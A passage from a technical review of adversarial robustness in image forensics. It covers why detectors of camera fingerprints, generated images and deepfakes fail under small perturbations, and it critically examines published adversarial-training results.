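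Now suppose that an attacker who knows the pattern subtracts half of it, which changes each pixel by 0.5 levels. Every change lowers the sum, so together they lower it by 500,000, to the threshold. Subtracting any more takes the sum below the threshold. (In a file that stores only whole levels, the attacker can change every second pixel by one level instead.) A budget of 8/255 allows changes sixteen times as large, which could lower the sum to −7,000,000.

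An attacker who doesn't know the pattern gains almost nothing from the same budget. If they change every pixel by 8 levels in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, as the noise does, and typically shift the sum by only 8,000. Barni and Tondi make the same point with sources that emit zeros and ones. Suppose one source emits ones 50% of the time and another 60%. An attacker who turns one symbol in ten from 0 to 1 makes the first source look like the second. Noise that flips one symbol in ten at random leaves the first source at 50%, so the analyst can still tell them apart.

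This is why the secrecy of a camera fingerprint matters. The gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels is the pattern itself, so an attacker with white-box access doesn't have to guess it, and the first PGD step is already in the right direction.

A better detector wouldn't help either. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest error any classifier can achieve when each class consists of Gaussian noise around its own average. It shows that an attacker with a per-pixel budget ε can erase every feature smaller than ε. In the example, the class averages lie 0.5 levels on either side of the midpoint, so the threshold is 200 × (0.5 − ε) standard deviations away from the attacked images, which gives the following errors.

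| Budget (grey levels) | Standard deviations left | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | practically 0 |
| 0.4 | 20 | practically 0 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.495 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 50% |

These figures assume that the attacker may alter images of both classes. An analyst who worries only about fingerprint removal can lower the threshold. At a threshold of 25,000, which is five standard deviations above the average for unmarked images, the attacker has to remove 97.5% of the fingerprint. But subtracting one level per pixel removes all of it and uses only an eighth of the usual budget.

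### Noise as a defence

The analyst might be able to mask the perturbation by adding far more noise than the attacker is allowed to, and rely on averaging over the million pixels to keep the fingerprint readable. Randomised smoothing does this with a mathematical guarantee. The analyst makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer.

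Suppose that the most frequent class appears with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

R = σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer. The length of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes 2. With only two classes the formula shortens to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

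A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the proof uses the classifier most vulnerable to that shift. Among all classifiers that give the top answer with probability p_A before the shift, this is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. That boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the input, so a shorter shift leaves most of the copies on the correct side. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about the classifier.

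The correlation test is a linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier does not change its answers, and that the certificate equals the distance to the boundary. In the example, that distance is 500 grey levels, which is the length of a change of 0.5 levels at each of a million pixels.

The defender can choose σ = 125, about half the full brightness range, which would bury the picture in visible noise. The threshold would still be four standard deviations away, so the detector would classify 99.997% of the noisy copies correctly, and the certificate would be 125 × 4 = 500. With twice as much noise, the threshold is two standard deviations away and the certificate is still 250 × 2 = 500. The fingerprint stays readable in both cases, but changing the noise level doesn't change the certificate.

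No other classifier can raise this cap for both versions of the picture. The marked and unmarked pictures are a distance of 1,000 apart, so if both had a certified radius above 500, the image halfway between them would have two different guaranteed labels. Smoothing can therefore certify a radius of at most half the trace's length for both pictures, while a perturbation of 8 levels at every pixel has a length of 8,000.

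Larger pictures don't improve the comparison. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, and the same is true of the fingerprint. A picture with four times as many pixels tolerates twice the noise and has twice the certified radius, but a change of 8 levels per pixel is also twice as long. To turn the Gaussian certificate into a per-pixel guarantee, the defender divides the certified radius by the square root of the number of pixel values. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that the guarantee shrinks at least this fast for a broad class of noise distributions that add independent noise to each pixel.

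The certificate also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies, even when the classifier gives them all the same label. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with that many copies took them 110 seconds.

Averaging works for the fingerprint because the analyst knows which pixels should be brighter and which darker. The analyst has no such pixel pattern for the gaps in a compression histogram. In the example with steps 5 and 3, the gaps repeat every 15 units of the coefficient. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 15 grey levels would reduce the amplitude of this repeating pattern by a factor of more than 300 million, and no photograph has enough coefficients to reveal what is left.

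### Ignoring small changes has a cost

A detector that ignores all small changes also ignores those that change the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish sensitivity-based adversarial examples, where the model's answer changes but the right answer does not, from invariance-based ones, where the right answer changes but the model's does not. They write ε* for the smallest change that gives an image a different right answer. A model that keeps the same answer beyond ε* must be wrong about some image at that distance.

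They tested this on MNIST, the only image task on which researchers had achieved robustness to large perturbations. One model was proven to label 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range. One of the researchers then redrew 50 digits by hand within that limit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the old label for images that people now read differently. On digits that the researchers had successfully changed within a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did.

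The two results are consistent because Yang and colleagues measured distances between images already in the datasets, while Tramèr and colleagues made new images that lay closer to the originals. MNIST contains no such redrawn digits, so the overly robust models still scored 99% on ordinary test images. Forensic test sets, however, often contain both versions of a picture, for example before and after recompression. A detector that gives the same answer everywhere within eight levels of the original will also give that answer for the recompressed copy, so it loses accuracy even on images that no one has attacked.

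A detector could avoid that loss by using another feature that survives the budget and correlates with the label. Tramèr and colleagues found such overly robust features in MNIST, where the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well. A forensic training set could have a similar feature if its forged pictures were brighter than the authentic ones or showed different subjects. A detector that learned this difference could achieve high clean and robust accuracy on that dataset without reading any trace, but it would fail on forgeries from elsewhere.

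The analogy with digits is imperfect, however. People can look at a redrawn 3 and agree that it is now a 5, but whether a photograph is a forgery depends on its history, and the halfway image in the separation argument could be either genuine or forged.

### Where the limit does not apply directly

The argument is strongest for processing that leaves the scene alone, such as recompression or the removal of a fingerprint, because the images before and after form a pair. Real and generated images don't come in such pairs. A photograph of a harbour and a generated portrait differ by far more than 16 levels at many pixels, and a survey like that of Yang and colleagues would probably find real and generated images well separated. That separation wouldn't make robust detection practical, because the nearest stored example is a poor guide to the label of a new photograph of a new scene. The more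 important comparison is between a generated picture and a possible photograph of the same scene, with sensor noise in place of the generator's marks, but no dataset is likely to contain that photograph.

Bhagoji and colleagues extended the limit to classes without natural pairs. Their method matches images from one class with images from the other, using each image at most once and allowing only pairs within 2ε. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one image in each pair wrong, so if 60% of each class can be matched, even the best classifier errs at least 30% of the time on two equally common classes. For whole populations, the best possible matching gives the lowest achievable error exactly. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives related bounds that depend only on how the classes lie relative to each other.

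These bounds are hard to use in practice. Bhagoji and colleagues compared two classes from each of three standard datasets, with 2,000 images per class, and found little of interest under per-pixel budgets because the classes were too far apart. A sample of real and generated images would probably also yield few matches, even if the full populations overlapped.

Detectors may also use evidence that is larger than the budget. Garbled lettering or an impossible shadow in a generated picture survives a change of eight levels, as does the damage a strong median filter does to sharp edges. A detector that relies on such cues can be robust without violating the limit, but its robustness then does not come from the faint trace.

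A detector can be both accurate and robust only if the perturbation budget is less than half the size of the trace. For the ±1 pattern, that limit is half a grey level, but the smallest nonzero per-pixel budget for an ordinary 8-bit image is one grey level, which is twice the limit.

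## What happens when standard adversarial training is applied?

The separation limit rules out a detector that is both accurate and robust when the budget is too large for the trace. Training for that goal anyway could produce a detector that guesses, one that still works on clean images but has no protection against attack, or one that has switched to a coarser feature the attacker can't reach. Published experiments show all three outcomes, sometimes within one table.

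### Four detectors and three training methods

*Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete test on generated images. It covers four detectors that use different evidence: CNNSpot learns artefacts of any kind across the whole image, FreqNet concentrates on high frequencies, NPR models the relations between neighbouring pixels, and UnivFD classifies the output of CLIP. The two datasets are ProGAN, which has 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from a single generator, and a sample of the same size from GenImage, whose fakes come from eight generators.

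The experiments compared three versions of adversarial training. The first, plain PGD training, is the min-max method described earlier. TRADES minimises the loss on the clean image plus a penalty that grows as the detector's output on the attacked copy moves away from its output on the clean one. Randomised adversarial training (RAT) also adds random noise to the network's weights, which is meant to make the result more stable. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

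| Detector | Training | ProGAN, clean | ProGAN, PGD | GenImage, clean | GenImage, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Standard | 99.89 | 0 | 95.49 | 0 |
| CNNSpot | PGD | 50.63 | 49.90 | 50.67 | 49.72 |
| CNNSpot | TRADES | 50.12 | 6.54 | 55.22 | 9.41 |
| CNNSpot | RAT | 50.17 | 0.90 | 50.02 | 0.74 |
| UnivFD | Standard | 98.76 | 0 | 91.79 | 0 |
| UnivFD | PGD | 69.61 | 0 | 49.73 | 0.68 |
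| UnivFD | TRADES | 95.49 | 0 | 56.81 | 0.04 |
| UnivFD | RAT | 98.32 | 0.20 | 51.78 | 15.94 |
| FreqNet | Standard | 95.78 | 0.09 | 95.83 | 0.09 |
| FreqNet | PGD | 57.82 | 45.27 | 50.00 | 42.67 |
| FreqNet | TRADES | 50.63 | 8.36 | 68.50 | 17.17 |
| FreqNet | RAT | 50.69 | 0.49 | 66.17 | 24.82 |
| NPR | Standard | 95.68 | 0.15 | 95.44 | 0.29 |
| NPR | PGD | 51.50 | 51.50 | 61.73 | 52.48 |
| NPR | TRADES | 51.50 | 16.16 | 51.53 | 50.58 |
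| NPR | RAT | 50.84 | 0.41 | 60.07 | 19.47 |

None of the 24 adversarially trained detectors exceeded 52.5% accuracy under PGD. The table shows at least two kinds of failure, which Zhang and colleagues group together as a performance collapse. After PGD training, CNNSpot's clean accuracy on ProGAN fell from 99.89% to 50.63%, so it could no longer tell photographs from generated images. UnivFD trained with TRADES on the same data lost little clean accuracy, classifying 95.49% of clean images correctly, but every PGD attack on it still succeeded.

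UnivFD's design may be the reason. It normally keeps CLIP frozen and trains only a linear classifier on CLIP's output. If the adversarial training followed that design, it could change only how much weight the classifier gives each CLIP feature, not how far a perturbation moves those features. Zhang and colleagues also tested UnivFD with a CLIP encoder that other researchers had adversarially trained on general images, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Clean accuracy was about 80%, but accuracy under PGD at 8/255, at least twice the encoder's training budget, was about 3% on ProGAN and 11% on GenImage. Defences can work better against attackers without access to the detector. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) reports that a simple defence significantly improved robustness to the strongest of five black-box attacks.

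Zhang and colleagues mention that, in an earlier study, Diao and colleagues also saw detectors collapse after adversarial training. The two findings aren't fully independent, because Diao co-wrote both studies.

### When 50% means a constant answer

On a test set that is half real and half generated, a detector that calls everything real scores 50%. It also scores 50% under any attack, because no perturbation changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust by the formal definition. CNNSpot's figures after PGD training (50.63% clean, 49.90% attacked) resemble those of such a detector. NPR's are even more suspicious. It scored exactly 51.50% on clean ProGAN images, under PGD, and under two of the other attacks, as one would expect if 51.5% of the test images belonged to one class and the detector chose that class every time.

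CNNSpot trained with RAT has the same clean accuracy, 50.17%, but drops to 0.90% under attack, so the attack can still change its predictions. If it calls nearly every clean image real, it gets the photographs right and the generated images wrong. An attacker then only has to change its predictions on the photographs to bring accuracy close to zero. Separate accuracies for real and generated images, or the AUC, would distinguish these cases.

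The training curves support the same conclusion for PGD training. Zhang and colleagues saw the loss settle at about 0.69, with small fluctuations. The loss on one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct label, so a detector that gives every image a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

A loss of ln 2 doesn't necessarily mean that training went wrong. Take a photograph and a generated image that the attacker can turn into the same halfway image, and let p be the probability of "generated" that the detector gives to that halfway image. The worst-case loss is at least −ln p for the generated image and at least −ln(1 − p) for the photograph. The average of these two bounds is smallest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2. If the training set consisted entirely of such pairs, no detector could do better than one that always gives a probability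 of ½. But a network that has learned nothing also has a loss near ln 2, so the loss curve doesn't show whether training has finished or never made any progress.

Individual numbers in the study may be unreliable. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is normally at least as effective as PGD alone, yet CNNSpot with TRADES scored 33.03% under AutoAttack and 6.54% under PGD. Such anomalies matter little, though, because the broad pattern is so consistent.

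As a control, Zhang and colleagues also adversarially trained ResNet-50 to distinguish dogs from cats, and the training did not collapse. This result makes a simple fault in their code or settings unlikely. It is weaker support for their claim that the collapse is unique to generated-image detection, because they tested only one object-recognition task, and the two tasks differ in much more than the size of the signal.

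### The mutual-information explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let Y be the label, Z the features that the network computes from a clean image, and Z̃ the features of the attacked copy. The attack shifts the features by ΔZ, so Z̃ = Z + ΔZ. On a balanced dataset the uncertainty about the label, written H(Y), is one bit before anyone looks at the image. If H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known, then

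I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

is the information that clean features carry about the label. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as an attempt to maximise the same quantity for attacked images, and divide it into two parts:

I(Z̃; Y) ≈ I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

The last term is the information the shift adds once the clean features are known. They argue that the two terms compete, and that training on attacked images removes the information from the clean features. When they tracked both terms during training, the shift term stayed low for dogs and cats as well as for generated images. The clean-feature term stayed near zero for generated images throughout.

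The formula resembles the chain rule of information theory, which is exact:

I(Z, ΔZ; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(ΔZ; Y | Z)

But the left side is the information available to an observer who sees Z and ΔZ separately, and the network receives only their sum. Zhang and colleagues assume that the sum leaves about as much uncertainty about the label as the pair does, because the pair determines the sum. The argument instead needs the sum to determine the pair, which it doesn't. For example, 3 and 4 add up to 7, but 7 alone isn't enough to recover the 3 and the 4.

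The approximation can fail badly even in a simple case. Suppose the feature is a single number, +1 for generated images and −1 for photographs. The attacker subtracts 1 from the first and adds 1 to the second, so every attacked image has the feature 0. The clean feature fully determines the label, so I(Z; Y) is one bit. Given the clean feature, the shift adds no information about the label, so the second term is zero. The formula therefore gives one bit of information for the attacked features, but they contain none. These attacked images are the halfway image from the separation limit, so the approximation fails in the situation that matters for a forensic detector.

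The measurements don't support the formula because they don't test it. Zhang and colleagues estimate I(Z; Y) as H(Y) minus the network's loss on clean images, and I(Z̃; Y) as H(Y) minus its loss on attacked images. They get the remaining term by subtraction, so the two sides always agree. A successful attack raises the loss and makes the result negative, but conditional mutual information can't be negative.

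The value of zero for clean features is also weaker evidence than it seems. In this method, zero means only that the loss is ln 2. The loss measures what the network's final layer extracts from the features, which may contain more information. The result still shows that the network did not learn to classify even the clean images on this task, unlike on dogs and cats, but the calculation doesn't explain why.

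### DIRE, LaRE² and the size of the residual

Jiang and colleagues tried adversarial training on DIRE and LaRE², the two trainable detectors in their study of reconstruction-based methods. They trained a separate detector for each of four generators, using 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 40,000 generated images per detector. For each detector, they varied the perturbation budget (1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels) and the number of PGD steps (1, 2, 4 or 8) used in training, then kept the version with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. They tested the selected detectors at a budget of 8 grey levels (8/255), using 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

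| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

A detector that always gave the same answer would score 50% in either of the attacked columns, so only LaRE² on FLUX clearly gained useful robustness. On the other three generators, adversarial training raised LaRE²'s robust accuracy from close to zero but greatly reduced its clean accuracy. DIRE also lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, which Jiang and colleagues call an optimisation collapse. This differs from CNNSpot's result because DIRE still classified between 64% and 86% of clean images correctly.

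To explain the difference between the two detectors, Jiang and colleagues compare how much an attack changes a detector's features with how large those features were to begin with:

ρ(x) = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the feature map computed from the image x, x_adv is the attacked image, and the double bars stand for length. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9 for both photographs and generated images on all four generators, which means the attack changed the reconstruction residual by about 90% of its own size.

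Suppose the residual of a generated image has length 100 and would have to grow to 130 to resemble that of a photograph. An attacker who can add a change of length 90 in a chosen direction has three times what is needed. During adversarial training, the classifier is trained on residuals in which the attacker's contribution is nearly as large as the original, which leaves it little to learn from. LaRE² had lower values of ρ, with the lowest on FLUX, where it also became most robust. Adversarial training reduced its ρ further, so a low value is partly a result of successful training as well as a condition for it.

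Jiang and colleagues describe this as a low signal-to-noise ratio, but random noise of the same size, up to 8/255, did much less damage, and DIRE still classified about 85% of the FLUX test set correctly. As with the camera fingerprint, the harm comes from aiming the perturbation. ρ is also a flawed measure of the danger because it compares the change with the whole feature map instead of with the difference between real and generated images. A feature could have a small ρ and still be easy to flip if the two classes were very close together.

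The training procedure could instead explain the DIRE result. Running PGD through the diffusion model at every training step would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues computed the residuals once and perturbed those directly. They converted a pixel budget of 8/255 into a residual budget of 0.0089, which is about 2.3 grey levels if residuals and pixels use the same scale. In the final test, the attacker perturbed the pixels and could use the full reconstruction process to maximize the change in the residual. The detector therefore faced a stronger attack than the one it was trained against.

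LaRE²'s training attack also ignored how pixel changes affect the error map, yet LaRE² reached 90.3% on FLUX. However, its classifier receives the image as well as the error map, and FLUX pictures may differ from ImageNet photographs in contrast, composition or finish by much more than eight grey levels. If the classifier learned such a difference, we could infer little about reconstruction traces from its robustness on FLUX.

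### Studies in which it worked

Several studies, most of them on faces, report that adversarial training succeeded. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, trained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on three collections of real faces and two of generated ones. PGD reduced the undefended detectors' accuracy to 0% on all five. After adversarial training, accuracy under attack was between 71% and 99.98%, and clean accuracy stayed near 100% except on one generated collection, SDFace, where it fell to about 84%. The researchers don't state the perturbation budget, so their results are hard to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues.

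Each of the five collections contains only real or only generated faces, so a detector can do well by recognising which collection an image came from. Sun and colleagues saved all images as JPEGs at the same quality and cropped them to the same size, but framing, lighting and retouching can still differ between collections. They also trained detectors on two collections, LFW (real) and SFHQ (generated), and tested them on all five. The table shows ResNet's results.

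| Test collection | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (real, used in training) | 100% | 92.67% | 64.07% |
| CelebA (real, new) | 94.35% | 1.58% | 0.55% |
| Selfie (real, new) | 41.36% | 11.05% | 6.37% |
| SFHQ (generated, used in training) | 100% | 100% | 99.73% |
| SDFace (generated, new) | 86.89% | 99.39% | 64.50% |

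Sun and colleagues cite the 64.50% on SDFace as evidence that robustness carries over to new data. But the same detector classified 98% of CelebA's photographs as generated. It seems to have learned what LFW looks like and rejected most other faces. When the researchers trained on CelebA and SDFace instead, the error went the other way, and the detector classified 98.5% of SFHQ's generated faces as real. The standard detectors had classified CelebA and SFHQ well, so adversarial training apparently replaced the feature they used with a coarser one that did not generalise.

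Outside faces, the success disappeared. On a dataset of ImageNet photographs and generated counterparts, ResNet's clean accuracy fell from 99.28% to 67.62%, and its accuracy under attack was also exactly 67.62%. Sun and colleagues confirm that the detector was giving a fixed answer. They suggest that faces follow a regular pattern in which inconsistencies are easy to find, while ImageNet's variety leaves the network without a general feature to learn. (Their results for a second non-face dataset repeat four figures from the LFW row of another table, probably a copying error.)

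In the same study, DIRE reached almost 100% accuracy under attack after adversarial training, which seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues. But Sun and colleagues' training algorithm calculates the perturbation by applying the classifier directly to the image, and runs the reconstruction only afterwards. If they tested the detector the same way, the attack never took the reconstruction into account. Their undefended DIRE also withstood the attack surprisingly well, with accuracies of 39% to 99.7%, whereas that of Jiang and colleagues fell to nearly zero.

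Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, retrained five detectors of manipulated faces, two of which read frequency traces or high-pass residuals. One fifth of the training images carried perturbations of up to 9/255. The average clean AUC changed little, from 0.954 to 0.943–0.955 depending on the training mix, although *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning* (2024) notes that adversarial training often reduces performance on unattacked data. When the training images included all three test attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 1.1%.

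The perturbations used in training and testing were generated using the original, undefended detectors. Nobody attacked the retrained detectors directly, so the experiment measures whether a detector can learn to cope with perturbations of a familiar kind. The results for detectors trained only on PGD images support this reading. PGD fooled them in at most 0.3% of cases, but a one-step attack within the same budget fooled the five detectors in 7% to 43% of cases. A detector robust to every change of up to 9/255 would have withstood both. On a second dataset the protection disappeared, and attacks succeeded slightly more often than before retraining (58.4% against 53.0%).

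*D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) also reports that adversarial training of the deepfake detectors in a CAPTCHA system cut the attack success rate from 32.26% to 2.27%. The attack had already failed about two times out of three before the defence, so this was an easier problem than the one Zhang and colleagues set.

### Telling the explanations apart

An excessive budget is the simplest explanation for the collapse, and Zhang and colleagues tested it by training CNNSpot on ProGAN at 4/255, 2/255 and 1/255. Clean accuracy stayed at about 51% at all three. Even the smallest budget may be too large, since a change of one grey level may already be large for such a trace. Changes of that size were enough for Carlini and Farid's attack. With a budget of zero, adversarial training becomes standard training, which gave CNNSpot 99.89% accuracy. Accuracy must therefore fall from near-perfect to chance somewhere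 between zero and one grey level. That range is still unexplored, but it can be tested because training, unlike an image file, can use fractions of a level.

The shape of that transition would help show whether the trace is too weak or the network gets stuck. If the trace is too weak, accuracy should decline at about the same budget however the training is set up. If the network gets stuck, that budget should depend on the learning rate and the starting weights, and a detector should stay accurate at larger budgets if it begins with standard training and the budget is then raised slowly. Zhang and colleagues stopped their TRADES runs early when validation results failed to improve, which could also have ended training for a network that was slow to start learning.

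A related method provides some evidence that training can fail even when the necessary information is available. *Beyond Semantic Priors* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on frozen CLIP features to recognise manipulated faces. It used sharpness-aware minimisation, which has the same min-max form as adversarial training but perturbs the classifier's weights instead of the image. With the recommended perturbation size of 0.05, the classifier learned three kinds of manipulation but could only guess on a fourth, NeuralTextures, whose traces are subtle. At 0.01, it learned all four. The features were identical in both runs, so they must have contained the information needed to detect NeuralTextures.

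Liu and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that the largest workable perturbation to the weights grows with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how consistently the training examples push the weights in the same direction. A weak signal and a failure of optimisation may therefore be the same problem. The parallel with pixel attacks is suggestive at best, because a change to the weights affects all images at once, while an attacker chooses a new perturbation for each image.

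A planted trace would more cleanly separate cases where no robust solution exists from cases where training fails to find one. Researchers could add a fixed pattern of +a or −a grey levels to photographs of dogs, with the signs reversed for the second class, and adversarially train a network to tell the two classes apart. Failure is unavoidable when the budget exceeds a. At smaller budgets, the correlation test shows that a robust solution exists, so if the network still ends up guessing, training has failed to find it.

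The claim about lost information needs a different check, which is to freeze CNNSpot's features after it has collapsed and train a new classifier on them using only clean images. High accuracy would show that the features still contained the trace and only the final layer had stopped using it. Accuracy near 50%, even with a flexible classifier, would support Zhang and colleagues' account but would not explain how the information disappeared.

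For DIRE, the test that needs the least compute is to attack the adversarially trained classifier directly on its residuals, within the perturbation limit of 0.0089 used in training. If the classifier withstands this attack and fails only when the attacker works through the diffusion model, the mismatch between training and testing is a large part of the problem. If it fails against both attacks, the weak residual is the better explanation. A test that needs more compute is to generate the training perturbations through the reconstruction as well.

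The successes on faces, and that of LaRE² on FLUX, need to be tested on images that differ only in their traces. One way to make such images is to pass each photograph through a generator's autoencoder and use the original and the reconstruction as the two classes, which removes most differences in subject, framing and lighting. A detector that remained accurate and robust on these pairs would have to rely on the trace.

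## Which changes to adversarial training have been tried?

When the perturbation budget is too large for the trace, no detector can correctly classify every version of an image within that budget, so researchers have tried weaker robustness requirements. Some train on a short list of edits that forgers use, or on perturbations computed in advance. Others start from a network that is already robust, or model the attacker as an opponent who must also commit to a choice. Most of these changes protect the detector against the attacks used in the experiment, but few of the experiments include an attacker who studies the retrained detector.

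### Training on the worst of several edits

PGD searches through all the images within a budget. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, replaced that search with a choice from a menu of six kinds of edit:

- shifting the JPEG grid and compressing again
- warping the image by less than a pixel
- removing the noise and adding synthetic grain ("regraining")
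- smoothing the seams around pasted regions
- slightly changing colour or brightness
- re-encoding the image as a social media app would.

For each training image, the procedure draws K = 3 edits at random, applies each one separately, and measures the detector's loss on the three results. It then trains the detector on the version with the highest loss, which is the one produced by

t* = the edit t among the K drawn that maximises L(f(t(x)), y)

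This method has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but the inner maximum covers only three candidates. These are drawn from six kinds of edit, so the most damaging kind is available for about half of the images. The detector has to handle only a few processed versions of each image instead of everything within ε, so the argument behind the separation limit doesn't rule out success. Two of the six edits resave the image, which also prepares the detector for compression.

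The detector combines a pretrained network that reads the picture's content with another that reads its high-pass residual. At test time it classifies three slightly altered copies of the input and averages the results. Fatima and colleagues trained it for two passes through DeepFakeFace, a collection of faces generated or altered by diffusion models and editing tools. They tested it on 240 images (118 real and 122 forged) of people who were not in the training set, and on six edited versions of each image.

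The AUC was 1.0000 on the unedited images and under all six edits. Regraining was the hardest edit, with 14 errors in 240 images (94.17% accuracy) at the usual threshold of 0.5. Fatima and colleagues then used separate validation images to choose the threshold that gave the best accuracy in the worst condition. This left two errors, both real photographs that the detector called forged, though elsewhere they report an accuracy that corresponds to three errors. Regraining replaces a camera's noise with synthetic grain, so a regrained photograph carries evidence of manipulation even though it is still labeled "real".

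These results are weak evidence about the training method. The perfect AUC on clean images may reflect an easy test set, and Fatima and colleagues give no figures for the same detector trained without the edits. They support the benefit under regraining with an improvement from 94.17% to 98.75%, but that improvement came from changing the threshold rather than the training. The test edits were the same six kinds as the training edits, with the same range of settings, and nobody tested the detector against gradient-based attacks. Every input was also resized to 384 × 384 pixels, which can destroy fine traces, so the detector may depend mostly on coarser evidence.

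### Starting from a robust encoder

A defender can also reuse a network that is already robust instead of training one from scratch. Zhang and colleagues tried this with UnivFD and the two CLIP encoders that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned on general images. PGD at 8/255 still defeated them. The encoders did much better against the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for a small total change instead of setting a fixed limit for each pixel. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

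| Version of UnivFD | ProGAN, clean | ProGAN, C&W | ProGAN, PGD | GenImage, clean | GenImage, C&W | GenImage, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.76 | 0.05 | 0 | 91.79 | 0.34 | 0 |
| PGD training | 69.61 | 41.58 | 0 | 49.73 | 49.43 | 0.68 |
| TRADES | 95.49 | 72.27 | 0 | 56.81 | 52.80 | 0.04 |
| Encoder tuned at 2/255 | 80.96 | 76.63 | 3.36 | 79.80 | 74.97 | 11.21 |
| Encoder tuned at 4/255 | 80.96 | 76.73 | 3.36 | 79.80 | 75.68 | 11.04 |

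On GenImage, adversarial training left UnivFD close to guessing, but the detector with a robust encoder classified about 80% of clean images correctly and kept most of that accuracy under the C&W attack. On ProGAN, its clean accuracy was 18 percentage points lower than the standard version's. Tuning makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes in pictures of ordinary things, so it may also have removed some of the fine detail that UnivFD had been using.

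Zhang and colleagues suspect that an encoder tuned on general tasks cannot learn how clean and attacked images differ in this task. A simpler explanation is that the PGD attack used two to four times the tuning budget. Running PGD at 2/255 and 4/255 would show which explanation is right, but they don't report that test. The two encoders in the last two rows also have the same clean accuracy to two decimal places on both datasets, and the same accuracy under PGD on ProGAN. Different budgets should produce different encoders, so the rows may come from the same network or contain a copying error. Either way, they can't show whether a larger tuning budget helps.

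### Does the protection carry over to other detectors and data?

A defence that fails against white-box attacks might still be useful against perturbations computed on a different detector. Serrano and colleagues examined this using a framework called DUMB ("Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and Balance"), named after three ways an attacker's situation may differ from the defender's. They kept the balance, which is the proportion of real and fake images, equal and varied the dataset sources and model architecture.

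The study trained its five face-manipulation detectors on the FaceForensics++ dataset and attacked images from that dataset and from Celeb-DF-V2. The attacks were PGD, its one-step version FGSM, and FPBA, which works on pixels and frequencies together. All the perturbations, of up to 9/255, were generated using undefended detectors. For each detector, the study compared standard training with eleven kinds of adversarial training, for a total of 1,920 evaluations.

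Without a defence, PGD fooled the detector it was computed on in 99.6% of cases and the other four in 89.8%. It transferred far more often than attacks did in the early studies of manipulation detectors, though with a much larger budget. FGSM transferred in 56.5% of cases and FPBA in 59.9%.

The next table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the detectors and the three attacks. "Own" means the perturbations in a detector's training set came from an undefended copy of that detector, and "several" means they came from detectors of different designs.

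| Perturbed images in training | Same detector, same dataset | Other detector, same dataset | Same detector, new dataset | Other detector, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, own | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, several | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FPBA, own | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| FPBA, several | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| All three attacks, own | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
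| All three attacks, several | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

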